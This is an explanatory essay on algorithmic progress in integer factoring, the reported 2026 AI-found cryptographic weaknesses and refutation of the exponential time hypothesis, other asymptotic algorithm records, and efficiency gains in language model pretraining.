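Faster methods look for two squares whose difference is a multiple of N, the number to be factored. Since x² − y² = (x − y)(x + y), the prime factors of N are then usually divided between the two brackets. The largest common divisor of N and x − y, which is easy to compute, is then a factor of N. Take N = 1,649:

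41² − 1,649 = 32
42² − 1,649 = 115
43² − 1,649 = 200

None of the results is a square, but 32 × 200 = 6,400, which is 80². So (41 × 43)² − 80² is a multiple of 1,649. Subtracting 80 from 41 × 43 gives 1,683. The largest common divisor of 1,683 and 1,649 is 17, which gives the factorization 1,649 = 17 × 97.

To find many such combinations, a program collects smooth values, whose prime factors are all small. Here 32 = 2⁵ and 200 = 2³ × 5² are smooth, but 115 is not, because it has the larger factor 23. A product is a square if each prime appears in it an even number of times, so 32 × 200 = 2⁸ × 5² is a square. Once the program has more smooth values than primes to keep track of, the product of some of them must be a square, and linear algebra finds which ones.

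The quadratic sieve, which Carl Pomerance devised in 1981, finds smooth values quickly. If 5 divides x² − N for some x, it also divides the value for x + 5, x + 10 and so on. The program can therefore mark every fifth value without doing any division, and then do the same for other small primes. The values with enough marks are smooth. The estimated number of steps is

exp(√(ln N × ln ln N))

where exp(a) means e^a and ln is the natural logarithm. The full formula multiplies the exponent by 1 + o(1), where o(1) is a correction that shrinks towards zero as N grows.

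### The number field sieve

In the quadratic sieve, the values that must be smooth have about half as many digits as N, and long numbers are rarely smooth. The number field sieve uses shorter values. John Pollard proposed it in 1988 for numbers of a special form, and other mathematicians soon extended it to all numbers.

It starts with a polynomial that equals N at a known point. For example, 1,649 = 11³ + 2 × 11² + 6 × 11 + 10, so x³ + 2x² + 6x + 10 equals 1,649 at x = 11. For each pair of whole numbers a and b, the program computes two values:

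a − 11b and a³ + 2a²b + 6ab² + 10b³

The program keeps a pair if both of its values are smooth. With a = −1 and b = 1, the values are −12 and 5. The first is an ordinary number, and the second measures the size of a matching element in a larger number system that contains a root of the polynomial. The program looks for a set of pairs whose product is a square in both systems. Replacing the root with 11 turns the second square into an ordinary one, so the difference between the two squares is a multiple of N, as before.

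For large N, the number of digits in the values grows only as roughly the two-thirds power of the number of digits in N. The estimated number of steps is

exp(1.923 × (ln N)^(1/3) × (ln ln N)^(2/3))

again leaving out an o(1) term. The constant 1.923 is the cube root of 64/9. The main change is that the power of ln N falls from 1/2 to 1/3. Neither formula is a proven bound, because both assume that the values are smooth about as often as random numbers of the same size.

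| Size of N | Quadratic sieve | Number field sieve | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 129 digits | 10^17.8 | 10^17.7 | 1.2-fold |
| 250 digits | 10^26.2 | 10^23.8 | 260-fold |
| 1,024 bits (309 digits) | 10^29.6 | 10^26.1 | 3,400-fold |
| 2,048 bits (617 digits) | 10^44.1 | 10^35.2 | 790 million-fold |

The saving depends almost entirely on the size of the number. According to the formulas, the two methods need the same number of steps at about 124 digits, and below that the quadratic sieve is faster. These figures are rough because the formulas leave out some terms, but the pattern matches what happened.

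### The record factorizations

Most of the record numbers come from a public challenge by the company RSA. The challenge numbers are named for their length in digits, except RSA-768, which is named for its length in bits.

| Number | Digits | Date | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| RSA-129 | 129 | April 1994 | Quadratic sieve |
| RSA-130 | 130 | April 1996 | Number field sieve |
| RSA-155 | 155 | August 1999 | Number field sieve |
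| RSA-200 | 200 | May 2005 | Number field sieve |
| RSA-768 | 232 | December 2009 | Number field sieve |
| RSA-240 | 240 | December 2019 | Number field sieve |
| RSA-250 | 250 | February 2020 | Number field sieve |

RSA-129, which predates the challenge, appeared in *Scientific American* in 1977, when Ronald Rivest, one of RSA's inventors, estimated that factoring a number of about that size would take 40 quadrillion years with the best algorithm and computers of the time. RSA-129 was factored 17 years later because algorithms and computers both improved.

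The record did not jump when the method changed. Between 1988, when Arjen Lenstra and Mark Manasse factored a 100-digit number, and 1994, the record rose by about 5.3 digits a year. The first record with the number field sieve came two years later and was one digit longer. However, it took less computing, roughly 1,000 years on a machine that executes a million instructions per second, compared with 5,000 for RSA-129, the 1994 record.

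The record then rose by about 7.5 digits a year between 1999 and 2009. The new method's better exponent therefore appeared as a gradual speeding up of the record's growth, years after the method was conceived. Faster computers also contributed. Grace found that the record grew by about 5.5 digits a year over the two decades before 2013, while computing power increased 10,000-fold, but could not establish how much of the growth was due to hardware. The formulas suggest that the new method mattered a lot by the time RSA-250 was factored, since the same amount of work with the quadratic sieve would have factored a number of only about 211 digits.

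Factoring made an early jump on numbers with a special form, which nobody used as encryption keys. In 1990 a team that included Pollard used the original version of the number field sieve to factor one such number, the 155-digit 2^512 + 1. The record for numbers without a special form was 116 digits at the time and didn't reach 155 until 1999.

Extrapolating from the smooth part of the record also misled forecasters. Around 2000 the mathematician Richard Brent fitted a curve to past records, assuming that the cube root of the number of digits rises linearly over time. The curve correctly predicted that a 232-digit number would be factored at the end of 2009. But it also predicted 250 digits in 2012, eight years too early, and a 1,024-bit number in 2018, when the public record was still 768 bits. One likely reason is that the record depends on how much computing researchers choose to use,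 as well as on what is possible, and their computing budgets hardly grew. Factoring the 232-digit number, RSA-768, took about 2,000 years of processor time on a single core, and factoring the 250-digit number, RSA-250, took about 2,700 on faster cores.

### The lattice result of November 2026

In 1994 Peter Shor discovered a polynomial-time factoring algorithm for quantum computers. It would break RSA, and a version of it would break elliptic-curve cryptography, the other main method that secures internet connections. Running it on real keys requires a much larger quantum computer than any publicly known. The US standards agency NIST has approved replacements that should resist quantum computers. Two of them, ML-KEM for exchanging keys and ML-DSA for digital signatures, rely on the difficulty of problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions.

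In July 2026, Anthropic reported that its model Mythos Preview had found attacks on HAWK, an undeployed candidate signature scheme, and on a weakened version of the widely used cipher AES. Neither attack affected systems in use.

On November 30 Anthropic published a more important result, a quantum algorithm for certain structured lattice problems of the same general kind as those behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA. For lattices built from a fixed number of blocks, its running time is n^O(log n), where n is the block size. This growth, called quasi-polynomial, is much slower than exponential. In *Now It Can Be Told*, Aaronson (2026), a computer scientist who writes about quantum computing, at first took the result to mean that some of the main post-quantum methods were "not really 'post-quantum' at all". After the paper appeared, Aaronson added that, according to Tsai (2026) in *Quasi-Polynomial Quantum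 Algorithms*, the running time is also exponential in a power of the number of blocks.

That second dependence matters because NIST's standards, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, become more secure by adding blocks while keeping the block size n at 256 (CIRG, *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography*, 2026). If we ignored the hidden constants and the number of blocks, n^(log n) would be 2^64 steps, which is feasible on ordinary computers. CIRG, a group of cryptographers who review such findings, estimates that the actual attack on the smallest versions of the standards needs far more than 2^1000 quantum operations, vastly more than the best earlier attacks need.

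The published result therefore does not break any system in use. In *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, Ryan (2026), of the security firm Trail of Bits, advised people who already use the standards to do nothing for now, since a rushed change could introduce mistakes. CIRG recommended continuing the move to post-quantum methods, because a quantum computer could break older methods with far less work. Anthropic found no better way to attack mainstream lattice systems with ordinary computers, and no better quantum attack on those that use unstructured lattices. Still, Tsai quotes a Reuters report that the result had lowered Anthropic's "long-term confidence" in the two standards, and CIRG expects the attack to improve.

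### The undisclosed weaknesses

A separate set of findings remains secret, and the evidence about it ranges from official confirmation to guesswork.

On November 25, Aaronson (2026) wrote in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* of being "virtually certain", based on multiple reliable sources, that AI companies were holding back one or more cryptographic "bombshells", but much less confident about what they were. Three days later, Basu and Sabin (2026) described the speculation in the Axios article *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets* and noted that AI had not yet publicly broken widely used encryption. Neither account tied the rumors to factoring. The review group, CIRG, started with 21 members. When Otto (2026) reported its launch on November 29 in *Cryptographers form review group in the midst of rumors over encryption discoveries*, there was still no public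 evidence of a practical break.

On December 2, the National Security Agency (NSA) and two other US agencies confirmed in a joint statement that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptography currently in use", but said that these posed no "immediate and widespread threat". The agencies did not name any affected algorithm. The NSA also told operators of classified systems to speed up their move to post-quantum methods. Its guidance told them to remove several other methods, including some that secure many websites, according to *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026).

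On December 5, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI confirmed in a joint statement that their researchers had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics, so they have always existed. They don't affect NIST's post-quantum standards and are unrelated to the lattice papers. The companies withheld their methods and the exact dates of discovery.

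More specific claims are unconfirmed, and much of the speculation concerns elliptic curves. To create a key, a program combines a point on a curve with itself a secret number of times and publishes the result. An attacker has to work out the secret number. Nobody has published a counterpart of the number field sieve for the standard curves. The best public attack on a 256-bit curve takes about 2^128 steps, which is why such short keys have been considered as strong as 3,072-bit RSA keys.

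In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, Valsorda (2026), who maintains a widely used cryptography library, inferred from the NSA's wording that 256-bit curves are probably broken or much weaker than people thought. Valsorda thinks RSA and a larger curve might still work as a temporary measure. *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) reports that the security expert Bruce Schneier heard from a reliable source that the 256-bit curve P-256 was "broken". Schneier cautioned that cryptographers may call a system broken when an attack takes less work than its designers intended, even if the attack is still impractical.

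The evidence for a factoring breakthrough is weaker. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) reports that Matthew Prince, chief executive of Cloudflare, had received a briefing and advised people to assume that both RSA and elliptic curves were affected. That advice may have been a precaution. *NSA urges post-quantum cryptography ASAP* (orthonormal, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, guessed that AI had found polynomial-time methods for factoring, elliptic curves or both, but offered no evidence beyond the NSA's warning. *Did AI rediscover a cryptographic attack NSA had known since 2015?* (Wang, 2026) cites the *Financial Times* for the claim that the discovery doesn't affect RSA. These reports don't yet give forecasters enough reason to count a jump in factoring.

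If the reports about elliptic curves are right, the gain there could be much larger than any in the history of factoring. The best publicly known general attack has had the same exponent since the 1970s, so even a modest improvement in the exponent would equal many years of progress at the previous rate.

More findings may follow, but perhaps not publicly. *AI Research Into Cryptography Is Paused* (Mowshowitz, 2026) cites reports by Axios and Reuters that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA they were making much faster progress than expected on breaking encryption. All three then paused the research. Soghoian, also citing Reuters, adds that the NSA has proposed security clearances for any researchers who continue and a "first look" for itself at what they find.

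### Thresholds and secrecy

Steady improvement in factoring can suddenly affect people who rely on a particular key size. In 1999, a research team needed months and hundreds of computers to factor RSA-155, a 512-bit number. In 2015, researchers at the University of Pennsylvania showed that anyone could factor a 512-bit key in about four hours for $75 of rented computing. Ordinary progress had made sites that still used 512-bit keys vulnerable to almost any attacker, although those keys had once stopped most of them.

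The same arithmetic shows how far current keys are from the threshold. By the formula for the number field sieve, factoring a 1,024-bit number takes about 200 times as much work as RSA-250, or roughly 540,000 core-years. A government with a million processor cores could do that in about six months. A 2,048-bit number would take about 600 trillion core-years, more than anyone could carry out, and the key would still be safe if computers were 1,000 times faster. But if a new method reduced the work by the same factor as the number field sieve did over the quadratic sieve at this size, the task would take about 800,000 core-years, or less than ten months on the same million cores.

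The NSA warns that adversaries are already collecting encrypted messages to read once they can. A factoring method fast enough to break the encryption may therefore make years of stored messages readable, along with new ones.

Forecasters would have trouble seeing such a step coming, because the people who make it may have good reasons to hide it. Clifford Cocks, a mathematician at the British intelligence agency GCHQ, worked out a method equivalent to RSA in 1973, and the agency kept it secret until 1997. Wang suspects that the NSA knew of a weakness in elliptic curves by 2015, but this is speculation. The public record of code-breaking can therefore show no change for years after a breakthrough. Even when the owners admit to a discovery but withhold the dates and methods, as Anthropic and OpenAI did, outsiders cannot tell whether it came from one idea or from many small gains.

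Actions can reveal some of what is kept secret. Anthropic and OpenAI had planned to finish moving their own systems to post-quantum cryptography several years from now, but they now plan to finish in the first half of 2027.

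## The 2026 refutation of the exponential time hypothesis

Anthropic and OpenAI are keeping their attacks on current encryption secret, but they published another discovery about hard search problems in full. In late October 2026, both companies released algorithms that refute the exponential time hypothesis (ETH), along with proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Theorists had relied on ETH for 27 years. Its refutation is a good test of whether a major theoretical advance makes any program run faster.

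### What the hypothesis ruled out

Trying every assignment of n variables takes 2^n steps. Faster methods have existed for decades for 3-SAT, in which each clause has at most three entries. *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False* (Cook, 2026) gives the example of a 1985 algorithm by Burkhard Monien and Ewald Speckenmeyer, which takes about 1.618^n steps. For 100 variables, that is roughly 10^21 steps instead of 10^30. Since 1.618^n equals 2^(0.694n), the algorithm can handle 44% more variables than exhaustive search in the same time. Researchers later lowered the 0.694, but the running time was still 2^(cn) for some fixed c.

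In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi, building on work with Francis Zane, proposed the exponential time hypothesis (ETH), the conjecture that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs time 2^(cn) for some constant c above zero. Under ETH, researchers might keep lowering c, but they could never get it arbitrarily close to zero. This is a much stronger claim than P ≠ NP. If the fastest algorithm for 3-SAT took 2^√n steps, P would still differ from NP, but ETH would be false.

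The strong exponential time hypothesis (SETH) concerns k-SAT, in which each clause has at most k literals. It states that for every ε > 0 there is some k for which no algorithm solves k-SAT in time 2^((1−ε)n). Under SETH, the best possible saving over exhaustive search shrinks toward zero as clauses get longer. SETH implies ETH.

Theorists used both hypotheses to argue that other problems are hard. If a quick reduction turns 3-SAT formulas into instances of another problem without making them much larger, a fast algorithm for that problem would also solve 3-SAT quickly, which would contradict ETH. Fortnow lists some of the results in a post on the blog Computational Complexity. Under ETH, finding the largest clique (a set of points that are all linked to each other) in a network of n points takes exponential time, and for cliques of a fixed size k, checking every set of k points is essentially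 the best possible method. Under SETH, comparing every pair is close to the fastest way to search n long lists of zeros and ones for two that never have a one in the same position.

Brunner, Demaine and colleagues estimate in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (2026) that hundreds, if not thousands, of lower bounds were based on ETH. These bounds helped to explain why the textbook algorithms for many problems "have resisted improvement for decades" (*Exhaustive Search Is Hard to Beat in Constant Depth*, 2026).

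### Two refutations in two days

OpenAI announced on October 26 that one of its internal models had refuted ETH, and Anthropic released its own refutation the next day. According to Anthropic, an internal Claude model found the core algorithm on October 16, without human input, in 14 million tokens (word fragments) of output. Researchers then worked with Claude to improve the presentation. *Limits and Constants of OpenAI's Claimed ETH Refutation* (Dias and Lima, 2026) dates the first version of OpenAI's preprint to October 17. The two companies therefore seem to have reached the result independently at almost the same time.

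Both algorithms count all the solutions of a formula, which is at least as hard as finding out whether it has one. For any fixed k, their running time on k-SAT is

2^(O(n log log n / √log n))

multiplied by a polynomial in the length of the formula. The O hides a constant factor in the exponent. As n grows, log log n grows more slowly than √log n, so the exponent becomes an ever smaller fraction of n. For any c above zero, the running time eventually falls below 2^(cn), which contradicts ETH. Because SETH implies ETH, it is false too.

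OpenAI's Lean proof covers a slightly weaker bound than its paper. Lean can confirm that a proof establishes a formal statement, but people still have to check that the statement means what it should. Szeider checked the statement in OpenAI's proof and found that it correctly expresses the intended result, with a running time that is still subexponential. OpenAI also arranged for Impagliazzo, Paturi and the complexity theorist Ryan Williams to study the proof.

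Simpler proofs followed quickly. Shiva Kintali posted one on the day of OpenAI's announcement, and Ryan O'Donnell had posted another by October 28. For each ε above zero, Kintali gives a separate algorithm that runs in 2^(εn) times a polynomial. This refutes ETH but doesn't give OpenAI's exact bound. In late November, Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass posted an 18-page elementary proof, compared with about 60 pages for OpenAI's. Cook (2026), in *An elementary refutation of ETH*, quotes Mazor and Pass as saying that they used ChatGPT extensively but the main ideas were their own. *Asymptotic Spectral Geometry and the Complexity of Tensors* (2026) refutes ETH by another route.

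### How the algorithm works

OpenAI's paper contains two methods. Dias and Lima explain the one in the main text, which starts by expressing the number of solutions arithmetically. Each clause scores 1 if an assignment satisfies it and 0 if it doesn't. The product of all the clause scores is 1 if the assignment is a solution and 0 otherwise. Adding up these products over all assignments gives the number of solutions.

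This sum is easy to compute when the formula splits into separate parts. Suppose 100 variables form two groups of 50, and no clause contains variables from both. A program can count the solutions for each group and multiply the two numbers. That takes 2 × 2^50 trials instead of 2^100, about 560 trillion times fewer. But hard formulas don't split like this. In a random formula, many clauses link the two groups no matter how the variables are divided.

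The algorithm gets around this by changing the formula gradually until it does split. Take Dias and Lima's example, which has two clauses:

(x or y) and (y or z)

Five of the eight assignments are solutions: all four with y true, and the one with y false and both x and z true. The clauses share y, so the formula doesn't split. Now write 1 for true and 0 for false, and replace y in the second clause with the mixture

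(1 − T) × y + T × z

At T = 0 the mixture is y, so the formula is unchanged. At T = 1 the mixture is z, so the second clause becomes (z or z). The formula then splits into (x or y), which has three solutions, and (z or z), which has one, so the sum is 3 × 1 = 3.

Between these values, a clause can have a fractional score. The score of (a or b) is 1 − (1 − a)(1 − b), which gives the right answer when a and b are 0 or 1 and also works for fractions. With this rule, the sum over all eight assignments is 5 − 2T. This is a straight line, so its value of 3 and slope of −2 at T = 1 determine it everywhere. At T = 0 its value is 5, which is the number of solutions to the original formula.

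Larger formulas give curves instead of lines, but the curves are still polynomials in T. A polynomial of degree d is fixed by its values at d + 1 points, or by its values and derivatives at fewer points. The algorithm computes these at values of T where the formula splits, reconstructs the polynomial and evaluates it at T = 0. To keep the degree low, it first breaks the formula into many formulas with fewer clauses, then replaces each variable that appears often with copies that must all have the same value.

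Two complications use up most of the saving. First, no single value of T removes every link in a hard formula, so the algorithm lets clauses in one group use summaries of another group, such as how many of its variables are true. It has to go through every combination of summary values, but it can treat the groups separately for each one. Second, the rates of change take a lot of computation, because the formula splits exactly at T = 1 but not at T = 0.999, where the second clause still depends slightly on y.

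Counting within smaller groups is faster but requires more summaries, and using fewer values of T requires more rates of change. OpenAI's method balances these tradeoffs by letting the number of groups grow with n, but only about as fast as √log n / (log log n)². Each group's share of the variables therefore shrinks slowly, and counting within a group still takes time exponential in its size. The slightly better bound in OpenAI's main theorem comes from the second method, in an appendix, which combines tables of numbers along a network.

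Anthropic's algorithm also works on a network, which Majdoddin (2026) describes in *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm*. The network has K nodes, with a string of bits on every link and a table of numbers at every node. The nodes at the two ends of a link must use the same string. The algorithm replaces these requirements with a sum of positive and negative terms that take less computation, merges groups of nodes, and repeats the process on the smaller network.

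Each additional round of merging squares K, the number of nodes the algorithm can start from, and divides the exponent per bit by √2 (about 1.4). Squaring K doubles log K, so the exponent shrinks in proportion to 1/√log K, which explains the √log n in the bound. Progress is slow because halving the exponent takes two rounds, which raise the size of the network to the fourth power.

### How large the input has to be

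To see what the bound means for particular inputs, suppose that the hidden constant is 1 and that the logarithms are to base 2.

| Variables (n) | Exponent in the running time |
|---|---|
| 2^16 (65,536) | n |
| 2^64 (about 10^19) | 0.75n |
| 2^256 (about 10^77) | 0.5n |
| 2^1024 (about 10^308) | 0.31n |

At 65,536 variables, the bound is no better than exhaustive search. Its exponent falls below the 0.694n of the 1985 algorithm only beyond about 2^86 variables, and is halved only when the number of variables approaches the number of atoms in the observable universe, roughly 10^80. Even where the saving is large, nobody could run the algorithm. With 2^64 variables, it would reduce the number of steps from 2^n to 2^(0.75n), which still has more than four quintillion digits.

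The real constant is unlikely to be as small as 1. Dias and Lima calculated how many variables a formula needs before the bound beats exhaustive search, using natural logarithms as OpenAI's paper does. The number is about 10^32 for a constant of 2, 10^126 for 3, and 10^3517 for 10. They then calculated that the actual constant is about 600,000 for random formulas near the hardest ratio of clauses to variables. For these formulas, OpenAI's proof guarantees a gain over exhaustive search only once the number of variables reaches about 160 billion digits.

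An algorithm can run faster than its proof guarantees, so Szeider used the parameters in OpenAI's paper to work out what its algorithm does on smaller inputs. The version that attains the main theorem's bound searches exhaustively on every input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses, a number with 39,457 digits. It checks the input's size at the start and uses the faster method only if the base-2 logarithm of that size, rounded up, is at least 2^17, or 131,072. The method in the main text also tries every assignment unless the formula has at least 2^(10^10) variables. OpenAI's algorithm is therefore slower than the one from 1985 on any formula that fits in a computer's memory, and far slower than a solver such as Kissat on most industrial formulas.

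Anthropic's algorithm has the same problem. Its paper notes that the bound in terms of the number of clauses beats exhaustive search only when the logarithm of that number exceeds 8,000. According to Majdoddin, both companies' papers say plainly that their algorithms are not meant to be run.

### Attempts to bring the threshold down

By October 30, three days after Anthropic's release, Majdoddin had used Claude models to improve the algorithm. For formulas with as many clauses as variables, the size at which it overtakes the best known methods fell from about 2^33858 clauses to about 2^420. For 3-SAT in general, the estimated crossover fell from 2^(2.2 trillion) variables to 2^(8.6 billion). The improved algorithm still has no practical value, because even 2^420 is far more than the number of atoms in the universe.

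Majdoddin calculates that no method in a class that includes Anthropic's algorithm can beat the best known algorithms for general 3-SAT on inputs with fewer than about 2^6000 variables, whatever the method's constants. A useful version would need a new kind of building block, and Majdoddin argues that this wouldn't be enough by itself. OpenAI's second method falls outside the class, but Majdoddin estimates that, even with plausible improvements, it would beat the best known algorithms only above about 2^370,000 variables.

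Dias and Lima found a different limit on OpenAI's first method. A simple program can count a formula's solutions in one pass if its clauses form a chain, such as (a or not b) and (b or not c) and (c or not d). But on a chain with n variables, the version of the method that works directly on clauses takes at least 2^(c × n^(1/3)) steps for some constant c, under their assumptions about how long each part of the computation takes. The method improves on exhaustive search by balancing the running times of its parts, and it doesn't use the formula's structure. Practical SAT solvers appear to succeed on industrial formulas because of that structure, so the new method gives little reason to expect faster verification of chips or software.

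The techniques could still prove useful elsewhere, as happened with the research that followed the ellipsoid method. Majdoddin found that on networks with four nodes, a version of Anthropic's technique takes about N^3.93 steps, where N is the number of possible strings on each link. The two older kinds of method that Majdoddin compares it with need at least N^4. For N = 1,000, this would be a 1.6-fold speedup if the hidden constants were equal. This gain is small and depends on recent results about matrix multiplication, but unlike the gain on 3-SAT, it doesn't require an impossibly large input.

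AI Impacts measures a jump by how many years of progress at the previous rate it equals, and for the refutation that number depends on the quantity being tracked. Between 1985 and 2026, researchers several times lowered c, the constant in the 2^(cn) running time for 3-SAT. If c had kept falling by a constant percentage each year, it would never have reached zero, so the refutation equals infinitely many years of progress in c, but no progress in the time needed to solve any real formula.

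### Which problems inherit the algorithm

A faster algorithm for 3-SAT helps with another problem only if translating that problem into a formula doesn't add too many variables. The refutation therefore didn't make the traveling salesman problem any easier. Fortnow points out that it also doesn't give a faster algorithm for subset sum, which asks whether some of n given numbers add up to a target. The best algorithms for that problem still take roughly 2^(n/2) steps.

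For example, a simple encoding of the traveling salesman problem as a 3-SAT formula uses one variable for each combination of a stop and a position in the tour, so 20 stops require 400 variables. Even an algorithm that solved 3-SAT with N variables in 2^(N/10) steps would need 2^40 steps for this formula, while the best traveling salesman algorithm needs about 2^20.

Subexponential algorithms for every problem in NP would require solving 3-SAT in time 2^(n^o(1)), where the exponent grows more slowly than any fixed power of n, such as n^0.01. The new exponent grows much faster than this, almost as fast as n itself.

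Some problems benefit, at least in theory. *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) names vertex cover, which asks for a small set of points that touches every link in a network, and independent set, which asks for a large set of points with no links between them. But the paper reports no known gain for most of the problems it studies, because they require the chosen points to form a connected network. A natural way of expressing this requirement in a formula uses about n log n variables rather than n, and the extra factor of log n is larger than the saving, so it cancels the saving out.

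### Lower bounds without their support

Now that ETH has been refuted, a proof that ETH implies some lower bound is still valid, but it no longer gives a reason to believe the bound. As Fortnow notes, this doesn't make the bound false. There may be no faster algorithm for that problem, or there may be one that nobody has found. *WIRED* exaggerated when its headline about the refutation declared decades of computer science research "irrelevant".

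But some of the bounds are false. A clique in a network is an independent set in the network that has links exactly where the original has none, so the new algorithm for independent set also finds cliques faster than ETH implied was possible.

For cluster editing, researchers needed a further proof. The problem is to decide whether adding or removing at most k links can turn a network into separate groups, with every pair of points linked inside each group and no links between groups. Yixin Cao and Jianer Chen had conjectured that an algorithm could solve it in time subexponential in k, but others showed that this was impossible if ETH held. The refutation of ETH reopened the conjecture. A fast algorithm for 3-SAT didn't settle it directly, because the usual reduction made the formulas too large. *Cluster Editing in Subexponential Fixed-Parameter Time* (2026) showed how to transfer the running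 time from 3-SAT to cluster editing.

Most of the other lower bounds could survive with a small change. Brunner and colleagues propose basing them on the satisfiability hypothesis (SH), which Richard Stearns and Harry Hunt put forward in 1990, nine years before ETH. SH states that no algorithm solves SAT on inputs of length L in time 2^(L^(1−ε)), for any fixed ε above zero. The new algorithms don't contradict SH, because they don't reduce the exponent to n raised to a fixed power below 1, such as n^0.99.

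Under SH, the old lower bounds become only slightly weaker. For example, ETH implied that the running time for finding a round trip through every point of a planar network (one that can be drawn without crossing lines) has an exponent that grows at least as fast as √n. SH still rules out an exponent of n^0.49. With 10,000 points, and again ignoring constants, √n is 100 and n^0.49 is about 91.

It is unclear how safe SH is. ETH had also survived for decades before two AI systems refuted it in the same month. Brunner and colleagues discuss weaker hypotheses that theorists could use if SH fails too. Proofs that rely on no hypothesis would be safer, but *Exhaustive Search Is Hard to Beat in Constant Depth* describes such proofs as far beyond current techniques for general models of computation.

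### Other records of the same weeks

AI systems also broke several other asymptotic records in October and November 2026. Nobody has yet reported a program that runs faster because of these results. The table shows the most time that three of the new methods could save at realistic input sizes, if the old and new methods had the same hidden constants.

| Problem | Earlier method | New bound | Largest saving |
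|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum spanning tree | n × α(n) | n | 4-fold |
| Fourier transform of a billion numbers | N log N | N√log N | 5.5-fold |
| Product of two 10,000 × 10,000 matrices | n^3 | n^2.25 | 1,000-fold |

A minimum spanning tree is the set of links with the lowest total weight that connects every point in a network. Aaronson reports in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026) that Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song found an algorithm that computes one in time proportional to the size of the network. They credit the main ideas to OpenAI's 6.2 Astra model. The problem had been open for decades, but there was almost nothing left to gain in practice, because the previous bound was larger only by a factor of α(n), which doesn't exceed 4 for any network a computer could store. Researchers already had a linear-time algorithm that makes random choices, so the new result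 mainly shows that the randomness is unnecessary.

The Fourier transform splits a signal into its component frequencies. Since the 1960s, the standard method has used about N log N operations for N numbers. On October 6, OpenAI published a method that reduced the log N to roughly (log N)^0.9999999999999. For a billion numbers, that saves less than one operation in a trillion. On November 24, according to Aaronson, OpenAI lowered the exponent to 1/2 and proved that it can't go lower. More precisely, the new count is N(log N)^(1/2+o(1)) linear gates, which are simple steps such as adding two numbers after multiplying them by constants. The o(1) term could increase the count at realistic sizes. The count also excludes the time to move data in and out of memory, which can matter as much as the arithmetic.

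*On the recently proposed o(n log n) integer multiplication algorithm* (Harvey, 2026) describes a similar result, a new algorithm that reduces the time to multiply n-bit whole numbers from n log n to n(log n)^(1−ε) for some small ε. Most experts had believed that n log n was the best possible. Harvey had not checked most of the details but found the result plausible. If ε were 0.01, the algorithm would save about 3% of the time for billion-bit numbers, ignoring any increase in the hidden constant.

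Matrix multiplication could matter much more, because it takes up most of neural networks' computing time. The schoolbook method takes about n^3 steps for two n × n matrices, and Volker Strassen found a method in the late 1960s that takes about n^2.81. On October 6, OpenAI lowered the exponent to 9/4, or 2.25. On November 24 it proved that no method can have a lower exponent, settling a question open for more than half a century.

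For matrices with 10,000 rows, a method with an exponent of 2.25 would take 1,000 times fewer steps than the schoolbook method and about 170 times fewer than Strassen's, if the constants were equal. A program that came close to that speedup would make AI much cheaper to train and run on existing chips. But a hidden constant of 1,000 would cancel the gain over the schoolbook method at that size. With a constant of one million, the new method would be faster than the schoolbook method only for matrices with more than 100 million rows. A matrix of that size would take up 20,000 terabytes, even at two bytes per entry.

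## Training efficiency of language models

Training a language model is also a search. A model is a long formula with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters, and developers look for values that make it predict text well. In the 1980s Avrim Blum and Ronald Rivest proved that finding values that fit a set of examples exactly is NP-complete, even for a network of three artificial neurons. But developers only need values that work well rather than the best possible ones, and they find them through a very large number of small improvements.

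During pretraining, the first stage, the model reads text and assigns a probability to every possible next token. The training program calculates how a slight change in each parameter would affect the probability of the token that actually came next, then adjusts each parameter slightly to raise that probability. Developers turn the resulting base model into an assistant with further training, including reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for completing tasks.

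Pretraining loss measures how badly a base model predicts text it hasn't seen. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". A program looks up the probability the model gave to "chocolate" after "I really like", and does the same for every other token. It then averages the negative natural logarithms of these probabilities. If a model gives three correct tokens probabilities of 50%, 25% and 80%, its loss is 0.77, the same as if it had given each of them 46%. Researchers also call this number log-perplexity.

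### Computation needed for a given loss

Researchers measure algorithmic progress in pretraining by how much less computation a newer method needs to reach the same loss. Retraining old kinds of model at modern scale would cost too much, so they usually infer the saving from a scaling law. Weng (2026), in *Scaling Laws, Carefully*, describes the basic observation, which is that loss falls along a predictable curve as developers increase the model's size, its training data and the computation. A widely used version from 2022 is

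L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

where L is the loss, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the floor, the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and unlimited data. The other letters are constants that researchers fit to past training runs. Training takes about 6 × N × D arithmetic operations.

*Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) adds time to this formula. It assumes that better methods make each parameter and each token more effective by a constant percentage each year. If newer methods get as much from one billion parameters as older methods got from four billion, a one-billion-parameter model has an "effective" size of four billion. Gains in effective size and effective data multiply to give the gain in effective computation. For example, if effective size doubled every 24 months and effective data every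 12, effective computation would double every eight months.

They fitted the formula to about 231 models from 2012 to 2023, using published results on two standard sources of test text, Wikipedia articles and the Penn Treebank. They estimated that the computation needed to reach a given loss halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly five to 14 months. At the central estimate, efficiency grew 2.7-fold a year. Larger training runs contributed more than these efficiency gains to the total improvement over the period.

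This is much faster than the 22% a year that Koch and colleagues found for MILP solvers. A tenfold saving in computation equals 2.3 years of progress at the central rate for language model training, compared with 12 years at the MILP rate. A single new training method would have to reduce training computation about 20,000-fold to count as a moderate jump by AI Impacts' definition.

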